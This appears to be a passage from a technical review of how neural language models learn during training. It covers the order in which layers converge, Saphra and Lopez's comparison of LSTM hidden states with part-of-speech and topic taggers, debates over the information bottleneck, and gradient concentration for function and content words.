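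The finding led Raghu and colleagues to propose freeze training, which stops updating the lower layers partway through training. They used a linear schedule, under which the third layer of a ten-layer network would stop changing after 30 per cent of training. Freezing saves computation by skipping the gradients for the frozen layers, and over ten runs it also improved average accuracy on new images. The lower layers of these networks can therefore stop changing early without reducing accuracy. This does not prove that they had finished learning, because the upper layers could have adapted to the frozen layers' output. Morcos and colleagues later listed freeze training for recurrent networks as an open question.

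Raghu and colleagues present much less evidence on language. Their one LSTM figure shows that lower layers converged faster than upper ones in a stacked network trained on the Penn Treebank. Saphra and Lopez describe this network as having five layers.

### Wider LSTMs and the effect of weighting

Morcos and colleagues examined LSTMs more closely, using PWCCA. They trained their networks with the public code from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) and left its settings unchanged. That paper's standard model has three LSTM layers. The first two have 1,150 units each, and the last has an output of 400 units to match the embedding layer. The model is several times as wide as Saphra and Lopez's network probably was.

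Lower layers settled before higher ones in shallow LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, and in a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2. The result for the deeper network changed noticeably when Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with a plain average of the canonical correlations instead of the weighted one.

The choice of averaging rule can reverse the order. Suppose that two layers have 100 directions each, and that in each layer 10 strong directions each have 20 times the weight of any of the other 90. In the lower layer, the strong directions correlate perfectly with their final state, while the weak ones have reached only 0.5. In the upper layer, every direction is at 0.8. The plain average is 0.55 for the lower layer and 0.80 for the upper, so the upper layer seems ahead. PWCCA gives 0.84 for the lower layer and 0.80 for the upper, which puts the lower layer ahead.

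Differences in width could have a similar effect. If the deeper LSTM also had 1,150 units in its lower layers and 400 in its last, a plain average for a lower layer would cover almost three times as many directions as one for the last layer. Many of the extra directions might be weak and slow to settle, which would make the lower layers look less converged than the top one.

Morcos and colleagues defended the weighting partly by comparing it with cosine and Euclidean distance. These measures compare two states unit by unit, which is reasonable within a single run because each unit keeps the same index throughout training. Both showed bottom-up convergence, though with substantially more noise than PWCCA.

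The agreement among the three measures supports the result, but they are not fully independent because all of them give more weight to units or directions with large outputs. They suggest that the strongest part of each layer settles in order, lower layers first, but they provide much less evidence about the weak directions.

Most of the late change occurred in the unstable directions, which Morcos and colleagues regard as noise. They sorted directions by how well an early checkpoint agreed with the halfway point, so some of the stable group's apparent stability up to that point comes from the sorting itself. The group also stayed stable through the second half of training, which is more informative. The curve for the unstable group spikes at the halfway point, which Morcos and colleagues attribute to how they selected the group.

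When a self-comparison curve plots a plain average, the last part of its rise can mostly reflect directions the network may not need, because the correlations for the stable directions are already close to 1 and can add little. If the remaining directions are noise, a layer that reaches 0.95 after another layer has not necessarily learned anything later.

### Why Saphra and Lopez might have found the opposite

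In Saphra and Lopez's network, h1 converged slightly after h2. They briefly suggest that their much larger training set may explain the difference from Raghu and colleagues' result, since it gave the model enough data even in the early epochs. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done, for example, by training the same network on a corpus the size of the Penn Treebank.

The averaging rule is another possible explanation for the disagreement. SVCCA uses a plain average, the rule that changed the results for Morcos and colleagues' deeper LSTM. However, Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA and found that the lower layers of their LSTM settled first, so the rule cannot explain the whole disagreement. It could still easily change which of two layers appears to settle first when the difference between them is small. Rescoring Saphra and Lopez's checkpoints with PWCCA would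 show whether it did.

With fewer layers, a particular finishing order is also more likely to occur by chance. Two recurrent layers can finish in only two orders, so a network with no real tendency either way would produce each about half the time. Five layers can finish in 120 orders, which makes a full bottom-up sequence much less likely to occur by chance. Saphra and Lopez show the curves of a single training run, and the gap they describe is slight. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to know whether h2 would usually finish first.

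Also, h2 is the top layer of its network, and the very top layers were the exception in Raghu and colleagues' image classifiers. The two results could share a cause, such as the prediction task directly influencing the last layer. But Raghu and colleagues mention no such exception for their LSTM, so the parallel is only suggestive.

A change in h1 changes the input to the second LSTM layer, so it normally tends to change h2 as well. This gives bottom-up convergence a partly mechanical explanation. But h2 can still settle slightly before h1. The remaining changes in h1 may lie along directions that the second layer's weights largely ignore, or those weights may adjust to cancel the changes. Neither process requires h2 to learn its main content first.

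### What happens before the first checkpoint

Saphra and Lopez's first checkpoint comes after a full pass through 227 million tokens. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), which introduced WikiText-2, lists 929,590 training tokens for the Penn Treebank and 2,088,628 for WikiText-2, so 227 million tokens is equivalent to about 244 passes over the Penn Treebank or 109 over WikiText-2.

These numbers are large even by the standards of the models that Morcos and colleagues used. Merity and colleagues report training for 750 epochs on each corpus. Training on the Penn Treebank may have been shorter in practice, since an independent reimplementation, *awd lstm*, puts the main stage at 500 epochs. For WikiText-2, the training command in Salesforce Research's code also specifies 750. *Breaking the Activation Function Bottleneck through Adaptive Parameterization* (2018) reports that the model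 needs 700 epochs to reach its best performance on WikiText-2, so the later epochs were useful.

The table compares the runs. The numbers of updates are estimates based on the batch sizes and average stretch lengths in the papers.

| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | Saphra and Lopez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training set | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | about 227 million |
| Passes that equal 227 million tokens | 244 | 109 | 1 |
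| Epochs in the run | 500 to 750 | 750 | 50 |
| Tokens processed in the run | 0.46 to 0.70 billion | 1.57 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Updates in the run | 170,000 to 255,000 | 287,000 | 8.1 million |

By its first checkpoint, Saphra and Lopez's network had processed a third to a half as many tokens as Morcos and colleagues used in a full Penn Treebank run. That checkpoint came after roughly 162,000 updates, which is 64 to 95 per cent of the updates in a full Penn Treebank run and more than half of those in a WikiText-2 run. At that interval, Morcos and colleagues would have had only one checkpoint of each model before the end of training.

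Training on equal numbers of tokens or updates does not imply equal progress, because the networks differ in width and regularisation, and a model learns less about English from 244 passes over the same newspaper text than from one pass over 227 million different tokens. Still, the comparison suggests that h1 may well have been ahead of h2 at some point in the first epoch, before the curves begin. Saving a few dozen checkpoints during that epoch would have shown whether it was.

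This is close to Saphra and Lopez's explanation, because a large corpus and one checkpoint per epoch together produce the gap. But if the size of the corpus itself changes the order, h2 should also be ahead at the early checkpoints. If the spacing hides the usual order, a bottom-up phase should appear once the checkpoints are close enough together. Neither idea explains why h1 still lags behind h2. An early bottom-up phase could be over by the end of the first epoch, but that alone would leave the two layers level.

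### A curve that has to end at 1

When a study compares each layer with its own final state, every layer's score has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, whether or not the layer has stopped changing. If Saphra and Lopez had ended training after 25 epochs, all their curves would have reached 1 at epoch 25. Such a study can show how each layer approached its last checkpoint. Training the network for longer would show whether the layers had really settled.

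The curves also start above 0, because even untrained networks resemble one another to some extent when they process the same input. In Morcos and colleagues' image experiments, networks with different random starting weights had an average CCA distance of about 0.63 to 0.67 before training, which corresponds to a similarity of roughly a third. A layer's starting score also depends on its position and width. If one layer starts at 0.6 and another at 0.3, they will score 0.80 and 0.65 when each has covered half the remaining distance to 1, so the first will look more converged although both have made the same relative progress.

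Saphra and Lopez's cuts to the learning rate also affect the curves. After four cuts, each to a quarter of the previous rate, the same gradient moves the weights only 1/256 as far as it did at the start. Each layer's score may then level off because the steps are so small. The cuts apply to all layers at once, so they explain when the curves flatten better than they explain which layer is ahead. Morcos and colleagues found bottom-up convergence using Merity and colleagues' procedure, which keeps the learning rate constant and averages the weights late in training, so the pattern does not depend on learning-rate cuts.

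The most important limitation is that comparing a layer with its own final state doesn't show what the layer has learned. Suppose a researcher froze an embedding layer at its random starting values and trained only the layers above it. The embedding layer would score 1 at every checkpoint and appear to have converged immediately, although it had learned nothing. So an early rise in h1's score is not evidence that the network has learned parts of speech. To show that, Saphra and Lopez needed to compare their model with taggers.

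### The same question in transformers

Transformers now offer better evidence on the order of convergence, partly because some developers publish many checkpoints. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) studied five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia suite, a family of transformer language models trained on the same data in the same order. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. The paper used linear CKA to compare what each block adds to the stream at a given checkpoint with what it adds at the end of training.

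Earlier layers converged faster than later ones at every model size, and larger models settled sooner overall. After 20 per cent of training, average CKA in the largest model was about 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from the later layers, because more of them settled early in the larger models.

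These results count against the idea that a large corpus removes the bottom-up order. The models trained on a deduplicated text collection of 207 billion tokens, about 900 times as many as Saphra and Lopez had. The checkpoints are also dense early in training, covering steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps. Each Pythia update uses about 2 million tokens, so eight of these checkpoints fall within the first 227 million tokens, where Saphra and Lopez have none. The evidence is indirect because the studies differ in architecture and similarity measure, but it makes the spacing of checkpoints a more plausible part of the explanation than the amount of text alone.

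The comparison between model sizes is less secure than the comparison between layers, because all layers of a model share one learning rate but different models have different rates. The peak rate was 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00016 for the largest, so the smallest may have kept changing for longer partly because its updates were larger. All five models used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly during training and helps every layer settle.

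Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the layers' weights. They measured each weight matrix's effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions it uses, and divided it by the number available. Layers that used a larger share tended to settle earlier. For attention blocks, the correlation between the two properties was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. For MLP blocks, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The perfect correlation is limited evidence because the smallest model has only six layers and the researchers reduced each property to a yes or no. They stress that they did not test whether raising a layer's rank would make it settle sooner.

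A stricter measure gives a more cautious picture of the same models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes a layer by a list of example vectors, each labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. The method goes through a text, tries to rebuild each new vector from a few already on the list, and adds the vector if the error is too large. The similarity of two checkpoints is the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

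Leask and colleagues applied this measure every 10,000 steps to the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the first two layers reached a score of 1 before the end, in the last third of training, and the rest kept changing until training stopped. At the last checkpoint before the final one, the scores fell from each layer to the next, so the order is still bottom-up.

This conflicts with the CKA study less than it first appears to. Leask and colleagues tested none of the larger models, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues had also found that layers of small models reached their final state only towards the end. The measures also differ, since CKA can be high when the strongest directions agree, while the other measure reaches 1 only when two lists are identical. Because each addition to a list affects how well the method can rebuild later vectors, a small change in a layer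 may lead to many different entries. Leask and colleagues also probably measured the residual stream itself. The stream is a running sum, so any change in an early block carries over into the later states, which favours a bottom-up order.

Even when a layer's main structure has settled, the model may still be improving. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, giving them an identifier for each city but not its coordinates. In a task about the angles formed by cities, the model first grouped nearby cities while its loss barely moved. An arrangement resembling a map then emerged as the loss dropped. This arrangement was essentially fixed after about 15 per cent of training, but the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

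This is almost the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues saw in LSTMs, where many directions kept changing after performance had levelled off. The two findings are compatible, because Park judged stability mainly from projections of the most prominent structure, while Morcos and colleagues tracked all the canonical correlations, including those of weak directions. A model can also improve by making better use of a representation that no longer changes much. Park's models were small and their tasks artificial, so the 15 per cent figure may not apply to language. But together the two studies show that when a layer settles is a poor guide to when the network finishes learning a task.

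## When part of speech and topic appear, judged by similarity to trained taggers

Saphra and Lopez compared their language model with taggers to find out what it had learned, not just when its layers settled. If the model's hidden states resemble those of a part-of-speech tagger after a few epochs, and move towards those of a topic tagger only later, the model probably learned parts of speech first. The recurrent layers roughly followed this pattern, but the embedding layer behaved differently. Some features of the design could account for part of the pattern.

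### How the comparison works

In their preprint of November 2018, Saphra and Lopez assume that a language model contains the equivalent of several taggers. Its embedding layer should then resemble a tagger's embedding layer, and its recurrent layers should resemble a tagger's recurrent layer. Each of their taggers has one LSTM layer:

$$h^{e\prime}_t = \text{embedding}'(x_t)$$
$$h^{1\prime}_t,\, c^{1\prime}_t = \text{LSTM}'(h^{e\prime}_t,\, h^{1\prime}_{t-1},\, c^{1\prime}_{t-1})$$
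$$y_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(h^{1\prime}_t)$$

The primes mark the tagger's layers, and $y_{t+1}$ is the label of the next word.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a tagger on labelled text and freeze it in its final state.
2. Run it over 191,000 tokens of Wikipedia and store an activation matrix for each of its two layers.
3. After every epoch of the language model's training, run the language model over the same tokens and store a matrix for each of its three layers.
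4. Compute SVCCA between the two embedding layers, between h1 and the tagger's LSTM layer, and between h2 and that same LSTM layer.

Because the tagger no longer changes, any change in a curve comes from the language model. The tagger's LSTM layer corresponds more closely to h2 than to h1 because it also feeds directly into a softmax, although, like h1, it sits immediately above an embedding layer.

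The 191,000 tokens make up one fifth of the 100 longest Wikipedia articles. Saphra and Lopez held this fifth back when they trained and tuned the coarse part-of-speech and topic taggers. The language model did train on these articles, so it had probably processed the same tokens once by its first checkpoint and 50 times by its last. The network is too small to have memorised much of a 227-million-token corpus, so this probably affects the scores only slightly.

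### How well the taggers learned their labels

A comparison with a tagger is informative only if the tagger has learned its task. The published version of the study, reprinted in Saphra's thesis, reports these results for each tagger on new text from its own corpus. Perplexity expresses a tagger's uncertainty as a number of equally likely labels, so lower is better. The shuffled columns show results for taggers trained on labels drawn at random in the same proportions as the real ones.

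| Label set | Classes | Next-tag accuracy | Next-tag perplexity | Current-tag accuracy | Shuffled accuracy | Shuffled perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 50% | 4.3 | 93% | 21% | 8.9 |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 51% | 4.7 | 95% | 14% | 18.0 |
| Semantic tag, coarse | 14 | 55% | 3.5 | 91% | 22% | 9.0 |
| Semantic tag, fine | 67 | 50% | 5.6 | 88% | 17% | 21.5 |
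| Topic | 100 | 36% | 19.1 | 37% | 5% | 81.5 |

Even a good tagger may be only 50 per cent accurate here, because it has to label the next word before reading it. After "that", for example, the next word could be a noun, an adjective, a verb or something else, and no tagger could always guess which. When taggers label the word just read instead, accuracy rises to about 90 per cent or more for every label set except topic. Accuracy on topic hardly changes, because neighbouring words nearly always come from the same article.

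A tagger trained on random labels can learn how common each label is, but nothing else that carries over to new text. Its accuracy of 21 per cent is therefore probably close to the share of the most common coarse tag, and its perplexity roughly measures how uncertain the next tag is without context. Comparing the two perplexities in each row shows how much a tagger gains from context. For coarse parts of speech, perplexity falls from 8.9 to 4.3, a gain of about 1.1 bits per token. The gain is about 1.4 bits for coarse semantic tags, 1.9 for fine semantic tags and fine parts of speech, and 2.1 for topic. By this measure, the topic tagger learned the most about its labels, although it has the lowest accuracy.

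The preprint lists the same 50 per cent for coarse parts of speech, but only 28 per cent for fine parts of speech, 21 for coarse semantic tags and 16 for fine ones. Those semantic taggers would have been no better than the shuffled-label taggers in the published version. Saphra and Lopez do not explain the difference. They may have retrained the taggers or corrected the table. The ranking of the similarity scores is the same in both versions. If the early semantic taggers had learned almost nothing, their low similarity to the language model had little to do with meaning, and an identical ranking from better taggers is weaker evidence than it seems.

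### What counts as a high or a low score

In practice, two separately trained networks will not reach an SVCCA score of 0 or 1. To find a realistic upper limit, Saphra and Lopez trained a second language model with the same data and architecture but different random starting weights. They compared the first model at each epoch with the final state of the second. The similarity rose during training to a maximum near 0.64, and they did not expect any tagger to score higher.

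The similarity between two language models trained from different starting weights is a useful reference point, but a tagger's similarity to a language model could in principle exceed it. If a simple tagger uses only a few directions, a language model's layer might contain a good match for each, which would give a high average. Two language models each have many more directions, and some of these probably depend on the starting weights, which lowers the average.

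Saphra and Lopez also compared the layers of the language model with one another. The layers grew more similar over training, and neighbouring layers were more alike than distant ones. But each layer was more similar to the same layer of the second language model than to the other layers of its own network, even though the network computes h2 from h1 and the second model shares only its architecture and training data. A layer's role seems to shape its output more than its direct connection to another layer does, which supports comparing embedding layers with embedding layers and recurrent layers with recurrent layers.

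Even taggers trained on shuffled labels scored well above zero. For example, a similarity score of 0.3 for a part-of-speech tagger means little unless compared with the score for the same tagger trained on shuffled labels.

### The recurrent layers

In both recurrent layers, the coarse part-of-speech tagger was the most similar to the language model. The semantic taggers, both coarse and fine, were consistently less similar. The topic tagger was the least similar, and its similarity took the longest to stabilise. Saphra places the fine part-of-speech tagger between the coarse one and the topic tagger, along with the semantic taggers.

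In the preprint, a curve has stabilised when it varies little over several epochs and stays at or below its peak. It has converged when it stays close to its maximum. A curve that peaks early and then levels off somewhat lower has therefore stabilised without converging.

In the 2018 workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez report that the top layer's similarity to the part-of-speech tagger was high from the start and kept rising until the first cut to the learning rate. It then declined slightly and levelled off, while similarity to the topic tagger rose throughout training. The preprint describes the same pattern in h2 and adds that the semantic curves stabilised after the part-of-speech curve and before the topic curve.

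The published text no longer mentions the decline. Its abstract states that recurrent layers became more similar to a tagger's during training, which is compatible with a small late drop but gives a different impression. The size of the changes is also hard to judge from the workshop paper's figure, because Saphra and Lopez rescaled the scores to a maximum of 1. If they rescaled each curve separately, a fall from 0.40 to 0.38 would appear as a fall from 1 to 0.95, and the figure would not show how much lower the scores for topic were than those for part of speech.

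The decline begins when the learning rate is cut, so the cut may have caused it. Training the same network with a constant or smoothly falling learning rate would show whether the peak depends on the cut.

In the recurrent layers, the real topic tagger was consistently less similar to the language model than one trained on shuffled labels. This result is harder to interpret, and Saphra and Lopez changed their explanation between versions. In the preprint, they suggest that the language model actively removes long-range information early in training, perhaps to make short-range patterns easier to learn. In the published version, they suggest only that its hidden states do not yet capture enough context to identify a topic. Saphra returns to the stronger explanation in a later chapter of the thesis, writing that the LSTM "seems to initially remove topic information".

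The published explanation is safer, but it does not fully account for the result. If a language model had no topic information, we would expect it to be about as similar to the topic tagger as to the tagger trained on randomly shuffled labels. The difference may come from the taggers. A good topic tagger needs a hidden state that changes slowly, because the right answer stays the same for thousands of words. It can discard most of what distinguishes "in" from "that". Training on shuffled labels doesn't favor discarding any particular information, so that tagger's hidden state may still strongly reflect the last few words, as a language model's does. The shuffled-label tagger could then score higher even if the language model contained some topic information.

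This explanation is untested, but it shows that the shuffled-label score is not a true lower limit, since a real tagger can fall below it by specialising in something the language model represents weakly. By the same logic, a tagger might rise above it partly because its task preserves information about recent words.

### The first recurrent layer and the embeddings

The similarity between h1 and every tagger fell at first and then rose again. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the layer begins with simple properties useful for all the tasks, loses them, and then gradually develops a structure that it shares with each tagger.

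The embedding layers were highly similar from the start and became less so as training continued. Saphra and Lopez give a comparable explanation. Both networks learn properties of words that are easy to pick up and help with almost any language task, and the language model later replaces them with properties more useful for predicting words. The two researchers compare this to the common practice of starting a new network with word vectors from a different task, which works because much of what those vectors contain is generally useful. Saphra adds that the embedding layers remained much more alike across tasks than the recurrent layers did, even after the decline.

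Word frequency probably explains part of the high starting level. The 191,000 tokens have at most about 20,000 different embedding vectors, and a few dozen very common words account for a large share of the text. With 200 units, either network can have directions that pick out "the", "of" or the comma, and CCA will match those directions almost perfectly, whatever the vectors mean.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. Two embedding tables filled with random numbers would then have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.15, compared with about 0.001 if all 191,000 tokens had independent vectors. Two embedding layers can therefore appear similar before either network has been trained.

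The decline suggests that the language model's embeddings moved away from the tagger's, though they may not have lost information about parts of speech. Frequency does not explain the decline, because the words in the test text stay the same. SVCCA could fall because most of the variation among the word vectors came to reflect meaning, even if the vectors for nouns remained easy to separate from those for verbs.

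### Labelling the current word instead of the next

Saphra and Lopez chose next-tag prediction because they regard a hidden state as a forecast. To test the effect of this choice, they repeated the comparison in the published version with taggers trained to label the word just read. The curves kept their general shapes, but the ranking changed. Similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger fell sharply in every layer, while similarity to the fine part-of-speech tagger and the two semantic taggers often rose slightly. The coarse tagger no longer ranked first consistently in the recurrent layers, and the fine tagger was now the most similar.

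For only one label set was the next-tag tagger clearly closer to the language model than the current-tag tagger. If hidden states contained only predictions about the next word, this should have been true for every label set. The results fit better with the hidden state at "cats" containing both a prediction about the next word and details of "cats" that bear on it. The fine tags, unlike the coarse ones, mark "cats" as plural, and a language model needs this information to choose "live" over "lives". This may be why finer tags gave higher similarity for the current word, although Saphra and Lopez did not test the idea.

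The coarse and fine part-of-speech taggers, however, were trained on different corpora, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of tag detail. In later commentary, Saphra states that finer tags gave more similar hidden states, but the accompanying example swaps the two tagsets. The coarse and fine semantic tags would be a fairer comparison because they share a corpus. For next-tag prediction, the published text reports only that both were below coarse part of speech.

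Saphra and Lopez also checked whether the choice of test text mattered, since the three taggers trained on the Groningen Meaning Bank had not been trained on Wikipedia. On text from the Meaning Bank, similarity was generally higher, but not by enough to change their conclusions, and the curves had similar shapes. This makes it less likely that the low semantic scores come from a mismatch between training and test text. The taggers' training corpora still differed, and removing that difference would require training a coarse part-of-speech tagger on the Meaning Bank as well.

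### Does the language model learn parts of speech first?

Saphra and Lopez conclude that representing parts of speech is the natural way for a language model to perform well early on, and that longer-range categories such as topic become more useful later. The timing of the curves supports this, since similarity to the part-of-speech tagger was near its peak by the early epochs, while similarity to the topic tagger still had much further to rise. The heights of the curves are weaker evidence, because the tasks differ in how closely they resemble language modelling.

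Predicting the next part of speech is a coarser version of predicting the next word. If each word had only one possible tag, the language model's loss on a word would split into two parts:

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid \text{context}) = -\log p(y_{t+1} \mid \text{context}) - \log p(x_{t+1} \mid y_{t+1}, \text{context})$$

A language model's loss can be split into the loss from predicting the next word's tag and the loss from predicting the word given that tag. A model therefore cannot predict words well without implicitly predicting their tags. The split is not exact in English because some words have several tags, but word prediction and tag prediction still overlap heavily.

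Topic helps a language model predict words, since knowing that an article is about pets makes "cats" more likely, but the model never has to name the topic. It would therefore probably resemble a topic tagger less than a part-of-speech tagger, even if it learned both kinds of information at the same time. Only changes in similarity over training are evidence of which it learns first.

An early peak might have little to do with grammar. A network may learn to predict any broad group of likely next words before it learns to choose among individual words, and parts of speech are one such grouping. A direct test would assign each of the 20,000 vocabulary words to one of 17 arbitrary, fixed groups and train a tagger to predict the next word's group. If similarity to that tagger peaked just as early, it would suggest that the early peak reflects coarse prediction in general. The shuffled labels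 do not provide this test because each token is labeled at random, so the same word gets different labels in different places.

The number of classes could also affect the similarity scores. A softmax over 17 tags depends on at most 16 directions in the hidden state, because only the differences between the tags' logits affect its output. A softmax over 100 topics can depend on up to 99. Suppose 40 of each tagger's directions correlate with the language model at 0.9 and the rest at 0.2. A tagger that keeps 50 directions would score 0.76, and one that keeps 120 would score 0.43, although both have the same number of well-matched directions. The size of any such effect depends on how many directions Saphra and Lopez averaged over, which they do not report. The number of classes cannot explain the whole ranking, because the coarse semantic tags have only 14 classes and still scored lower than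 the 17 coarse parts of speech.

Tagger quality is a less convincing explanation for the differences in similarity. The topic tagger has the lowest accuracy as well as the lowest similarity to the language model, but it gained the most information from context, and the coarse part-of-speech tagger gained the least. A tagger that has learned more about its labels may be less similar to a language model because it specialises more.

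Coarse part of speech and topic share a corpus, so differences in corpus cannot explain the contrast between them. Such differences could explain the contrast between part of speech and semantic tags. But coarse part of speech lost its lead when the taggers labelled the current word, even though its corpus stayed the same, so familiar text alone cannot explain why it came first in the next-tag comparison.

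All the curves come from one training run with one checkpoint per epoch. The contrast between an early plateau and a long rise appears in both the workshop paper and the preprint, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. However, the two papers may describe much the same model. Smaller features are less certain, such as the slight decline after the first learning-rate cut and the exact order of the semantic curves. Part-of-speech similarity was already high at the first checkpoint, so the curves miss most of its growth.

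These points leave a narrower, fairly secure claim that the recurrent layers came to resemble a next-part-of-speech predictor within the first few epochs and kept moving towards a topic predictor long afterwards. It remains unclear whether this reflects grammar in particular or coarse next-word prediction in general.

It is also uncertain whether the late rise in topic similarity comes from longer memory. Saphra and Lopez cite Khandelwal and colleagues, who found that LSTM language models remember content words such as nouns for longer than function words such as prepositions. Saphra and Lopez suggest that this ability grows during training and makes topics easier to represent. But some content words identify a topic on their own, so better representations of single words could produce a similar rise. Running the networks on text that mixes sentences from different articles would help separate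 these explanations, because the late rise should largely disappear if it depends on long memory.

### Scaffolding, starvation and the information bottleneck

An early plateau for part of speech and a late rise for topic could mean that the network uses grammar to help it learn meaning. Saphra and Lopez find this explanation tempting but offer an alternative from research on image classifiers, called gradient starvation. Learning frequent, unambiguous features reduces the loss quickly, which leaves smaller gradients for rarer features and delays learning them. They describe an experiment in which other researchers brightened images according to their class, and the network was slower to learn the natural differences between the classes. Learning part of speech might likewise delay the learning of semantic features instead of helping it. Both explanations predict the same order, so the similarity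 curves cannot be used to choose between them. Saphra and Lopez propose weakening the link between a linguistic property and the language modelling task, then observing what the network learns.

For the initial dip in h1, they turn to the information bottleneck theory of Naftali Tishby and colleagues. The theory uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A good hidden representation $T$ of an input $X$ should keep what helps to predict the output $Y$ and discard the rest, which means minimising

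$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets the value of keeping useful information. According to the theory, training has two phases. In the first, the network gains information about both the input and the output. In the second, called compression, it loses information about the input while keeping what it needs for the output. The published paper contains a slip at this point, describing the second phase as a loss of information about the output. Saphra gives the correct version in the thesis.

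Saphra and Lopez suggest a possible explanation for the dip. The language model and the taggers all receive the same words, so if each network first stores as much as it can about its input, their hidden states should be alike. As the language model then discards whatever its own task does not need, it should become less similar to the taggers. Saphra and Lopez did not measure mutual information.

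The theory was already in dispute when they wrote. Its main experimental support came from a small network with seven hidden layers, between 2 and 12 units wide, which sorted 12-dimensional inputs into two classes. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result but found that it depended on the activation function. Compression appeared with tanh units but generally not with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Networks without a compression phase could still generalise to new data.

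The difference arises from how researchers estimate the information. The true mutual information between a continuous input and a noiseless network's hidden layer is usually infinite, so they first sort the activations into bins. As a tanh unit's weights grow, more of its outputs approach −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins. The estimate then drops towards one bit, although the exact outputs still differ. An LSTM's hidden units also pass through a tanh, and through gates that flatten out at both ends. A binned estimate could therefore show compression in Saphra and Lopez's network only because its units had saturated.

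Geiger (2020) reached a related conclusion in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review of 20 studies. Most noiseless networks give different inputs different hidden vectors, so each vector still identifies its input, and the true information about a fixed data set stays constant throughout training. The apparent compression is often geometric, with the vectors shrinking or gathering into clusters. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and good generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

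This matters for the embedding layer. In the preprint, Saphra and Lopez mention this layer as further possible evidence for the theory because its similarity also starts high and then falls. But as long as no two words have exactly the same vector, the vector identifies the word the network has just read, so no information about that word can be lost. The falling similarity therefore cannot reflect compression in the theory's strict sense, though it may reflect a new arrangement of the words.

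*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea for much larger models, using checkpoints of the OLMo2 language models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its method scales every hidden vector to length 1 and measures how widely the vectors spread over a set of random reference directions, first for all tokens together and then separately for each token or short sequence. The difference is an estimate of mutual information. The two larger models first gained information about the following text, then spent most of training slowly losing information about the preceding text. The smallest model completed the first phase but lost little information about the preceding text afterwards. Across 47 open models, those closer to the theory's ideal trade-off tended to do better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

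These results show that something like the two phases can occur in language models, but they offer little support for the explanation of the dip. Similarity to the taggers in h1 fell at the start of training and then rose, whereas Conklin and colleagues found that compression began as the loss levelled off and continued for most of training. Their estimate also measures the spread of vectors, so it may well capture the geometric effect that Geiger describes. If a model with a billion parameters struggles to compress, an LSTM with a few million might not compress at all, although it also had far less text to learn from.

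Opinion remains divided. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that networks are not guaranteed to reach an optimal bottleneck, and that even the late layers of language models hold very rich information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) survey earlier work in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They point to compression in some ReLU networks as well, and stress that the results depend strongly on the estimator.

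In their experiments on image networks, Spiridonov and colleagues avoid estimating mutual information. They train a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output, and compare the result with that for the same layer under random weights. A similar test would suit h1, with a decoder trained at each checkpoint to recover the current word and the few before it from the hidden state. If the dip reflects compression, recovery should get worse while similarity to the taggers falls.

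## Evidence from gradients and artificial languages on whether local structure comes first

The results of a tagger comparison always depend partly on the tagger. Saphra and Lopez also studied the order of learning without taggers, first using the gradients that update the network and later using artificial languages in which they controlled every pattern.

### Gradients for function words and content words

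After each prediction, training computes a gradient. For h2, this is a vector with one entry per unit, showing how the loss would change if that unit's value rose slightly. In their 2018 workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez measured how far such a vector depends on a few units by dividing its L2 norm by its L1 norm:

$$c(g) = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

They call this ratio concentration. A gradient with a single nonzero entry scores 1. In a layer of 200 units, a gradient with ten equal entries and zeros elsewhere scores 0.32, and one with 200 equal entries scores 0.07. Unlike SVCCA, concentration depends on the individual units, so rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees lowers its score from 1 to 0.71.

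Saphra and Lopez averaged the concentration for each word over all the positions where it was the correct next word. They then correlated these averages with word frequency at different points in training. They did this separately for closed classes, such as prepositions and pronouns, which rarely gain new members, and for open classes, such as nouns and verbs. Frequent closed-class words had highly concentrated gradients early on, but the trend soon levelled off. The gradients of frequent open-class words continued to become more concentrated.

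Saphra and Lopez link this to the network learning syntax before topic. Closed-class words clearly signal part of speech, while an open-class word such as "report" may be a noun or a verb. They suggest that the network first forms its structure around the clear signals, and that open-class words matter more later because they help to model topic.

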